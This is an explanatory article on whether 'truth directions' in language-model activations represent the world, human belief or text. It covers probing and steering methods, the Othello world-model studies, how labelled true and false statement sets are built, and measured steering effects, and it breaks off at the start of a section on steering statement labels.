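# Do truth directions in language models represent the world, human belief or text? Evidence from steering on labelled true and false statements

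## Truth directions, and why open text lacks the check that a board game has

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these lists, compare them between true and false sentences, and alter them during the computation. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these lists along which statements people have labelled true separate from statements they have labelled false.

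Two studies from 2023 started this line of work. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted a model's activity along such directions to make its answers more truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used plain statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and got models to call false statements true and true ones false. Both teams used Meta's LLaMA models, which are now old, but *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that the same kind of shift switched the labels in almost all cases on newer models, with Alibaba's Qwen as a partial exception. It is still unclear what the direction represents.

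### From a sentence to lists of numbers

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer first cuts "The city of Chicago is in Canada." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the full stop as a token of its own. Each token receives a starting list of numbers from a table that the model learned in training. The lists then pass up through the layers. In each layer a component named attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list and leave the earlier contents in the sum. For one token, going from layer *l* to the next:

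x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

Information flows only from left to right, so the activation over "Chicago" can't reflect "Canada", while the activation over the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark tested which activations affect the model's answer about whether a statement is true. They gave the model two worked examples, one about Tokyo marked TRUE and one about Hanoi marked FALSE, then the Chicago sentence and the words "This statement is:", which the model completes with its answer. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the sentence true, and stored every activation.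 They copied these activations into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much each copy raised the probability of TRUE relative to FALSE.

In the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, copied activations had an effect in three places. The first was the city name, where the activations probably encode which city it is. The second was the last word of the statement and its full stop, where Marks and Tegmark proposed that the activations store whether the statement is true. The third was the end of the prompt, where the answer has already formed. The 70-billion-parameter model shows this pattern for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

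### Probes and mean differences, with two numbers

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the invented ones below have only two. In this example, a researcher has recorded six activations, one for a false statement and one for a true statement about each of three cities. One city is obscure, one is moderately well known and one is famous.

| City | False statement | True statement | False plus (2, 0) | False plus (1, −1) |
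|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Middling | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Famous | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | (4, 2) |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, here whether a statement is true or false. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training starts from arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the errors on the labelled examples. In this case, training can produce the weights (1, −1), which subtract the second number from the first. Every false statement then scores 0 and every true one scores 2, so a threshold of 1 separates them perfectly. With real data, the researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in training.

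The mean-difference direction needs no training. The average true activation is (4, 2), the average false one is (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0). Marks and Tegmark call this the mass-mean direction.

The two methods disagree here because fame raises both numbers together, and the probe's second weight cancels fame out. The probe is therefore better at separating true statements from false ones, since on the first number alone the true statement about the obscure city ties with the false one about the famous city. But it is worse for steering. Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), moves each false statement exactly onto its true counterpart. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), also moves each one over the threshold, but it makes every city look one step more obscure, and it moves the false statement about the obscure city to the point (2, 0), where no statement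 lies. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of trained probes, and the mean difference mostly worked better in their own steering experiments.

A high probe score can mislead, for example if the probe itself creates the separation between true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, with random ones. Four kinds of probe then ranked a true statement about animals above a false one 50 to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With the trained weights they did so every time, so the separation comes from what the model learned.

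The wording of a statement can also be enough to predict its label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the character and word sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements. On number comparisons ("x is larger than y"), these classifiers reached 97 to 99% accuracy without a language model, so high accuracy from a probe trained and tested on such comparisons is weak evidence for a truth direction. On a harder test, with training on number comparisons and testing on statements about Spanish translations, the text-only classifiers scored 49%, while the published probes scored 97%.

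There is also no single truth direction for all purposes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions change from layer to layer, appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and shift when the prompt asks the model to judge correctness.

### Steering and flips

Probing alone shows a correlation, so the activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. Steering tests whether the model uses it. While the model runs, the researcher changes its activations from x to x + αθ, where θ is the direction and α sets the strength of the change, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual.

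The model normally completes the Chicago prompt with FALSE. When the researcher adds the mean-difference direction to the activations over the end of the statement, the model completes it with TRUE instead, a change called a flip. Subtracting the direction during "The city of Toronto is in Canada" can cause the reverse flip, from TRUE to FALSE.

A flip in the model's answer shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not what the direction represents. In work on a board game, researchers made the same kind of intervention and had much more to check it against.

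### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. They gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they excluded from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

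Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

The researchers next took an unfinished game, picked one square, and adjusted the model's activations until the probe indicated a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment over five successive layers, because later layers otherwise use information that the edit did not change. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit.

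A nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the model, an objection raised in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes then read over 99% of squares correctly, against about 75% with the colour labels. They could also edit a square by adding one vector at each layer, which is steering in the sense above. This left 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 without the edit.

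Garg's audit also supports the linear version. A classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes gets the colours right 80% of the time, which is better than the linear colour probe. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, that classifier reaches 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that deleting the probe's directions from the activations and training a new probe cuts accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing, so the model appears to have no second linear representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

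Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it does not rely only on the full board to predict moves. The training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work showing that a version trained on human championship games predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board.

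### What the rules supply

It is the rules of Othello that make these results so easy to interpret. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, write a game as a starting board, an update rule and a validation rule V, which takes any board and returns the set of legal next moves:

V : {black, white, empty}⁶⁴ → sets of moves

V depends only on the board, not on how the board came about or whether any game could produce it. If a researcher turns E6 from white to black inside the model, V gives the full list of moves that should follow, and a short program can compute that list without relying on anyone's opinion.

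V also scores the model's predicted moves rather than the edit itself. The researcher changes a disc, and the probe was never trained to predict moves. If the edited numbers only tracked which moves tend to follow which in the game records, we would have little reason to expect legal predictions on a board that appears in no record.

### No rulebook for Chicago

Suppose steering works, and the model answers TRUE to "The city of Chicago is in Canada." The border might then run further south, in which case Milwaukee may be Canadian too, or the sentence might be about a different Chicago. The model's answers about the city's currency, its senators or the state of Illinois might also need to change, but there is no function V that determines which ones.

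In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) analyse this difficulty for a related technique, model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about some fact. If a model is edited to accept that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The consequences of more drastic edits are even harder to work out. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or they might not have. Even for small changes, people struggle to label what follows. Hase and colleagues therefore built a restricted world from Wikidata facts, in which a statistical model computes the right probabilities after each change. Edited language models matched those probabilities poorly. The right answers can be computed in that world, as they can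 in a board game, only because it excludes open text.

Researchers who steer along truth directions can therefore score only whether TRUE became FALSE or the reverse. They score this against labels that people supplied, either directly or through sources such as a list of world cities, and they used the same kind of labels to find the direction. Marks and Tegmark made the test harder by finding a direction on one topic and steering on another, which guards against shared wording but doesn't provide a standard of truth independent of the labels.

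With the Chicago sentence the gap is easy to miss. The label "false" agrees with the map, with what almost everybody believes, and with what almost all text asserts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe, though they argue that the statements do separate truth from what is likely to appear in training data. Three readings of the direction are in play:

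- On the world reading, the direction represents whether a statement is true of the world.
- On the belief reading, it represents whether people, or some group of them, hold the statement true.
- On the text reading, it represents whether text asserts the statement or makes it likely.

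## How the sets of true and false statements are built and who supplies the labels

To tell whether a truth direction represents the world, human belief or text, researchers need statements on which the three disagree. Marks and Tegmark mostly chose statements that nobody would dispute, while Li and colleagues' study of inference-time intervention used questions that many people get wrong. In both studies, people decided which statements to label true.

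### Marks and Tegmark's templates

Marks and Tegmark made most of their sets by filling in templates, and took three further sets, including the largest, from earlier work.

| Set | Sample | Number of statements | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | one true and one false per city | gazetteer |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 | word list, checked by hand |
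| Number comparisons | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four." (true) | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" | arithmetic |
| Negations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." (true) | one per city or translation statement | reversal of the original label |
| Combined statements | "It is the case both that … and that …" | 1,500 with "and", 1,500 with "or" | logic applied to the city labels |
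| Companies | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg." (true) | 1,200 | business ranking |
| Common claims | "Rabbits can partially digest memories." (false) | 4,450 | two annotators per statement |
| Factual recall | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." (true) | 31,960 | earlier dataset |

The statements about cities use places with more than 500,000 inhabitants from GeoNames, an online gazetteer, excluding city-states and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Each false country was drawn as often as it appears in the true statements. China has many large cities, so if all the false countries had been drawn equally often, statements ending in "China" would mostly be true.

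For the translations, they paired half of a list of common Spanish words with the right English word and the other half with a random wrong one. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted words with several acceptable translations. The number comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

The combined statements join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". An "and" statement is true only if both parts are true, so Marks and Tegmark made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. Both parts are then true half of the time (1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2). In an "or" statement, each part is true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, so both are false half of the time.

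Marks and Tegmark followed three design rules: a clear scope, simple and uncontroversial statements, and controlled variety.

Marks and Tegmark use only declarative statements, and by "true" they mean factually correct. They exclude questions with answers ("What country is Paris in? France"), insincere opinions, and false sentences that a model writes because the prompt asked for a wrong answer. Without these exclusions, "true" might sometimes mean "sincere" or "what the user wanted".

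Simple, uncontroversial statements make a probe's failures easier to interpret. If a probe fails on an obscure statement, the model may have no truth direction, or it may never have learned the fact. The second explanation is less likely for facts the model has almost certainly learned. However, truth and common belief coincide on such statements. Marks and Tegmark's sample statements also include "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", labelled "true". Russia has controlled Sevastopol since 2014 and claims it, while most governments regard it as Ukrainian, so the label depends on how the gazetteer classifies a politically disputed city.

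Controlled variety means that the sets differ from each other, but each has one topic and one template, so little besides truth changes between statements within a set. The companies set is an exception because it has three templates. Marks and Tegmark found that the two directions along which LLaMA-13B's activations vary most for this set mainly reflect the template.

Because the sets differ, researchers can test whether a direction found on one set also works on another. Negated statements are especially useful for this. A model might only represent that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which would make both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" look true. A direction that separates true from false statements in both sets must therefore represent more than this association.

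### Statements from earlier work

Marks and Tegmark describe the three borrowed sets as more diverse, but sometimes ambiguous, malformed or controversial. The companies set comes from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which has 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics, Azaria and Mitchell turned entries in a table of facts into true statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they replaced the value with one from a random other row ("34"), drawing again if the two values were identical. This works well for atomic numbers, but two companies or two animals can share a property that the table words differently, so a statement labelled false may be true. The tables came from sources such as the chemistry database PubChem, National Geographic Kids and the Forbes ranking of large companies. Half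 of the statements on each topic are true, except for inventions, where *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) gives 53%.

For the sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known examples and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned.

The common claims come from 20,000 statements written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, which Casper, Lin and colleagues collected for *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023). Two contractors labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, which covers opinions, vague statements and uncommon knowledge. For 27.7% of the statements, only one contractor chose "neither". Marks and Tegmark kept only statements that both contractors labelled true or both labelled false, then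 removed surplus true ones to balance the set.

Some labels are questionable even though two people agreed on them. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labelled "true", although its truth depends on whether one is talking about botany or cooking.

The factual-recall statements come from a 2022 dataset by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which provides true endings and false alternatives. Later researchers have reused many of these sets, along with their labels. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) combines the city and translation statements with four of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, and adds negated, German and other versions to make 36 sets.

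### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) deliberately wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They tested their first questions on this model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on it.

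TruthfulQA labels a claim true only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that is true only within a tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. The true answers come from Wikipedia or another listed source, and many of the false ones come from internet searches for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories. When the question is where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers include a cemetery in Glendale, California, and the false ones include a grave under Disneyland.

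Two outside researchers tested Lin and colleagues' labels. One chose between a true and a false answer on 100 questions and disagreed with the labels on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They then revised 43 questions to make them less ambiguous. They estimate that people who read the instructions would disagree with 2 to 6% of their evaluations.

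To get labelled text from TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues joined each question to each of its answers, on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs. They stress that this covers only one aspect of truth, avoiding common misconceptions. Marks and Tegmark exclude question answering from their definition of truth. The two founding studies therefore found their directions using different kinds of text and different ideas of what "true" covers.

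### Testimony and calculation

Among the Marks and Tegmark sets, only the number comparisons have labels that rest on calculation alone. Anyone can work out that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four without consulting a source. The labels for negations and combined statements follow by logical rules from labels based on the gazetteer or word list. The other labels rest on testimony, meaning that the researchers relied on a person or reference work that states the sentence or something incompatible with it.

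Testimony connects the labels to belief and text, even when it is very reliable, as it is for the fact that Baghdad is outside China. A reader commenting on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post about the benchmark's weaknesses, counted the sources listed for TruthfulQA's answers and found that about 60% were Wikipedia pages. Labels from Wikipedia reflect what its editors accept, and language models are commonly trained on its text. TruthfulQA can therefore help separate truth from popular misconceptions, but it is much less useful for separating truth from informed opinion or from the text of reference works.

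The labels on the common claims are even closer to belief, because Casper and colleagues explicitly asked about common knowledge. The belief reading predicts that a truth direction will separate these statements well.

Translations pose a different problem because their truth depends partly on how people use words. Spanish speakers can't all be wrong about what "silla" means in the way that everyone could once be wrong about the shape of the Earth. Yet Marks and Tegmark used translations to measure the effects of steering, including for directions they had found using statements about cities or numbers.

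Number comparisons are the closest equivalent to the Othello rules, because a short program can compute every label. But human belief and text both match the arithmetic here, so these statements can't show whether a truth direction represents the world, human belief or text either. Garg's classifiers also labelled these statements almost perfectly without a language model.

### How wording gives the label away

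Garg's result is less surprising given how the comparisons work. A classifier given only the first number in "x is larger than y" would be right about 76% of the time if it answered TRUE whenever that number was in the upper half of the range. If it can also weight each possible second number, it can make the full comparison. The words alone determine the answer, so a text-only classifier can learn the ordering of the numbers.

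In TruthfulQA, the style of the answers can reveal which one is true. An early multiple-choice version showed one true answer among several false ones. Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on this version without seeing the question. Many of the reference answers paraphrase each other, so picking the odd one out can work. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes a version, created in response, that offers one true answer and one false one.

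Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, a study from September 2026, found that the new version has style problems too. It contains 790 pairs, because 27 of the original questions have no designated best false answer. They measured six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges
- its length in words
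- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

They trained a linear classifier on these features, which contain no information about the question or the facts, and tested it only on pairs it had not seen in training. It identified answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It also scored a random true answer above a random false one 71.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.715).

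Negation was the strongest cue. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues removed both negation features, the AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.592. They point out that negation often belongs in a true answer because the questions invite misconceptions. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, a truthful answer may well be "nothing".

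The same six features gave a higher AUC, 0.973, on HaluEval QA, a test that pairs accurate answers with invented ones. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. On the BoolQ and PIQA benchmarks, the AUC was close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues gave each pair a score for how strongly it supports the style cues:

b = sum of |β| × |Δ| over the features where the pair fits the overall pattern

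Here Δ is the difference between the true and the false answer on one feature, measured in standard deviations, and β is the classifier's weight for that feature. They removed the pair with the highest score, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. They then put back any pairs that did not raise the AUC above 0.53.

The cleaned version has 476 pairs, an AUC of 0.528 and a classifier accuracy of 52.2%. Fourteen language models rank in much the same order on it as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.915. Every category keeps at least one pair, but some lose a much larger share than others. Only 6 of 22 superstition pairs remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general "misconceptions" category. This loss matters for the question of what truth directions represent, because superstitions are a good example of belief differing from truth.

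Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether style cues mislead probes. They made 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedges and extra length, while the true answer is a plain positive statement. Language models wrote and screened the pairs, and the researchers checked them against sources. A probe on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the full TruthfulQA, chose the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. After training on the cleaned version, it chose the true answer in 45.0%. Training on 476 randomly selected uncleaned pairs gave 24.2%, so the improvement doesn't come from using fewer examples.

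Cleaning significantly improved the results for five of the nine models tested. It made no significant difference for any of the nine on 131 other pairs, which were written without instructions to reverse the style cues.

This is a serious concern for directions found with TruthfulQA, because they could partly represent whether an answer sounds like someone correcting a myth. Cleaning can't rule this out, since it targets only six features, and the Llama probe stayed below chance even after cleaning. Li and colleagues used an older model and more answers per question, so the figures don't show how much style affected their directions. Style is less of a concern with Marks and Tegmark's templates, because all statements in a set have almost the same form and "not" appears in either all of them or none.

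### A third label for statements the model can't judge

Marks and Tegmark and Li and colleagues both label every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes also need a third label, "neither". They define the labels in terms of the information that a model learned in training, which they call K:

- true, if K gives the statement enough support
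- false, if K gives its negation enough support
- neither, if K gives enough support to neither one

A correct label may not match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have encountered Bissau. If researchers still label the statement "false", the probe may learn their labelling choices instead of anything in the model. A single direction from false to true also has no separate place for statements the model can't judge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also criticise the common practice of reading only the last token, because the relevant information may appear earlier.

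Three sets take their labels from reference databases: GeoNames for city locations (as in Marks and Tegmark's set), DrugBank for medical uses of drugs, and WordsAPI for word definitions.

| Set | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medical uses | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

Researchers usually can't check what is missing from a model's training data, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names for the "neither" statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program built the names from letter sequences common in real ones. The researchers then searched databases and Google and removed names that already exist, which left 219 of the 500 invented cities. They label both a statement about an invented city and its negation "neither". With only two labels, one of the two statements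 would have to be labelled true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements, including the mean-difference probe, often confidently labelled statements about invented cities, drugs and words as true or false, even though they had a way to abstain. The researchers' own probe, which learns all three labels and reads every token, distinguished the groups and transferred between topics better.

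They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. Their probe's directions scored 1.93 on a scale where 1 means that both lie on a single line and 2 means that they are fully independent. If this is right, moving a statement away from "false" doesn't necessarily move it towards "true".

The third label, "neither", describes the model's information more than it describes the world. There is no city called Staakess, so one could reasonably call a statement about its location false. "Neither" is the right label only if the labels are meant to reflect what a model could have learned. Casper and colleagues' annotators used "neither" more broadly, for opinions and vague claims as well.

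Another weakness of statements with invented names is that a probe might detect unfamiliar spellings rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need more validation, and suggest testing models on real facts that emerged after their training data ended.

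## Steering along truth directions: methods and measured flips

Researchers have steered models along truth directions in two situations. Li and colleagues steer a model while it writes an answer to a question, then score the answer. Marks and Tegmark steer a model while it reads a finished statement, then measure whether it labels the statement TRUE or FALSE. The effect on labels has held up well in later work, but the effect on written answers looks much smaller in newer models, which already avoid many of the misconceptions that older models repeated.

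### Inference-time intervention, step by step

Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B could tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model wrote true answers. They developed inference-time intervention (ITI), a form of steering, to narrow this gap.

ITI acts on attention heads, the parallel parts of each layer's attention component, each of which produces its own short list of numbers. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The method has five steps:

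1. Join each TruthfulQA question to one of its answers, run the model on the text, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe for each head, using four fifths of the recorded data, to predict whether the answer is true.
3. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on the remaining fifth, and keep the top K.
4. For each of these heads, choose a direction θ from false to true, and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
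5. While the model writes an answer, shift the output of each chosen head at every token:

new head output = head output + α × σ × θ

α sets the strength of the shift. If a head's outputs had a standard deviation σ of 0.2 along its direction (an invented figure), an α of 15 would move each output by 3. Multiplying by σ scales the shift to each head's spread, because some heads' outputs vary much more than others'.

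Probes for truth did no better than guessing on many heads, but the best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, was 83.3% accurate. Li and colleagues tried various settings on a tenth of the questions and chose α = 15 and K = 48, which meant steering fewer than 5% of the heads.

Steering only the selected heads gave a combined score for true and informative answers of 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for steering all the heads. A third method steered individual numbers from across all heads, chosen by the size of their weights in one large probe. This made 55.3% of answers true, the highest share of the three, but so many answers were uninformative that the combined score was only 39.2%.

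### What happened to the answers

Li and colleagues scored the answers with two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, one that rates whether an answer is true and one that rates whether it is informative. They multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. A model can't get a high combined score by refusing to answer, since a refusal counts as true but uninformative.

They also ran a multiple-choice test, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to several candidate answers without having it generate text. The model succeeds if a true answer gets the highest probability.

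The table gives both results, as percentages, for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves.

| Model | Direction | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
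| LLaMA-7B | random | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | contrast-consistent search | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | probe weights | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | mean difference | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca | none | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca | mean difference | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | none | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna | mean difference | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of texts with opposite truth values, without labels for which text is true. Steering along random directions barely changed the scores, even at a strength of 20, so arbitrary disturbance of the model doesn't explain the improvement.

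The best-known result is Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues call this "truthfulness" in their abstract, but it is the combined score for true and informative answers. The difference hardly matters for Alpaca, whose share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, but it matters more for Vicuna. Vicuna's share of informative answers, calculated by dividing its combined score by its share of true answers, fell from about 93% to 84%, so part of its large gain in truth came from giving more uninformative answers.

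The prompt encourages refusals with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and with an example question asking for the square root of a banana. LLaMA-7B gave this reply more often as Li and colleagues increased the steering strength. But at the strength they chose, refusals explain only a small part of the gain in true answers. In the run for which they published every answer, true answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, while informative answers fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%.

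In the published answers on superstitions, steering changed 8 of 22 from false to true and none from true to false. Without steering, LLaMA-7B wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but with steering it wrote that the pieces will break.

Other flips are less impressive. Questions in one category describe a little-known person who shares a first name with a celebrity and ask for the surname. The scoring model counted 8 of 23 answers as flipped to true, but none of the eight gives the right name. In five of them, the model still names the wrong celebrity but adds facts about that person. For the investor Steve Jurvetson, for example, the original answer is "Steve Jobs", and the steered answer is that Steve Jobs co-founded Apple and ran NeXT, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Li and colleagues' human evaluation also found that the scoring model slightly overestimates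 truthfulness.

Multiple-choice accuracy on LLaMA-7B rose by only 3.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the combined score. In another comparison, which used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 25.9% while the combined score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Steering therefore changed what the model wrote much more than it changed which of the given answers the model gave the highest probability. This may be because the directions partly encourage more careful writing, which would fit the evidence that true and false TruthfulQA answers differ in style.

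Simple prompting did better than steering in the 5% comparison. Showing LLaMA-7B example questions with true answers gave a combined score of 49.5%, and adding ITI raised the score to 51.4%.

Li and colleagues also used the TruthfulQA directions, without further tuning, on three other question sets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains questions from trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU covers 57 academic subjects. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to pair with the true one. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are modest but hard to explain if the directions only counter the particular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

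### Smaller gains in newer models

LLaMA-7B and Alpaca had a lot of room for improvement. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested ITI and similar methods on models that score much higher to begin with. Without intervention, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives true and informative answers to about 61% of TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to about 76%.

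On a sample of 100 questions, the best version of ITI raised the share of true answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 66% to 68%, but lowered the share of informative answers from 69% to 65%. The share that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 56%, though Sun's table lists this 3-point drop as 2 points. Asking the model to reason before answering worked much better, raising the score from 61% to 73% on a sample of 200 questions.

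Sun's result is weak evidence that ITI does harm, because a difference of a few points on 100 questions could easily be chance. It is stronger evidence that the large gains from 2023 don't carry over. But Sun reimplemented the method and tried strengths of only 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues used 15 or 20. Unless the two implementations scale the shift differently, Sun may have steered too weakly to see the full effect.

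Sun also found that the choice of scoring model can reverse a conclusion. With a different method, a small trained add-on that adjusts the model's word probabilities, answers scored 1 point higher than ordinary answers under one scoring model and 21 points lower under another. Li and colleagues relied mainly on one pair of scoring models, so the exact size of their gains is uncertain too.

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) also reports small effects. ITI raised the truthfulness of LLaMA2-7B-Chat from 56.4% to 57.6% and its informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%, as scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

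Steering can still have an effect specific to the learned direction in newer models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a direction in Qwen2-7B using 200 questions and tested it on 617 others, steering both ways along it by up to a quarter of the typical size of the model's activations. The results at the two extremes differed by 9.1 percentage points. For a random direction and for one at right angles to the learned direction, the differences were under 1 point and not statistically significant. The 9.1 points compare steering towards truth with steering away from it, so the gain over an unsteered model could be much smaller.

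*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even weaker result. Pushing small models either way along a direction for correct answers had similar effects, and the few flips were concentrated on a handful of borderline questions. A direction for refusing to answer worked much better in the same models. The paper's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, while a correct answer requires a particular fact, which a direction can't supply. Labelling a statement TRUE or FALSE is more like refusing, since the model can always produce either word.

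### Steering the label of a finished statement

Marks and Tegmark steered labels of this kind. Based on their patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto, they intervened at the last word of the statement and its full stop, in a band of early and middle layers.

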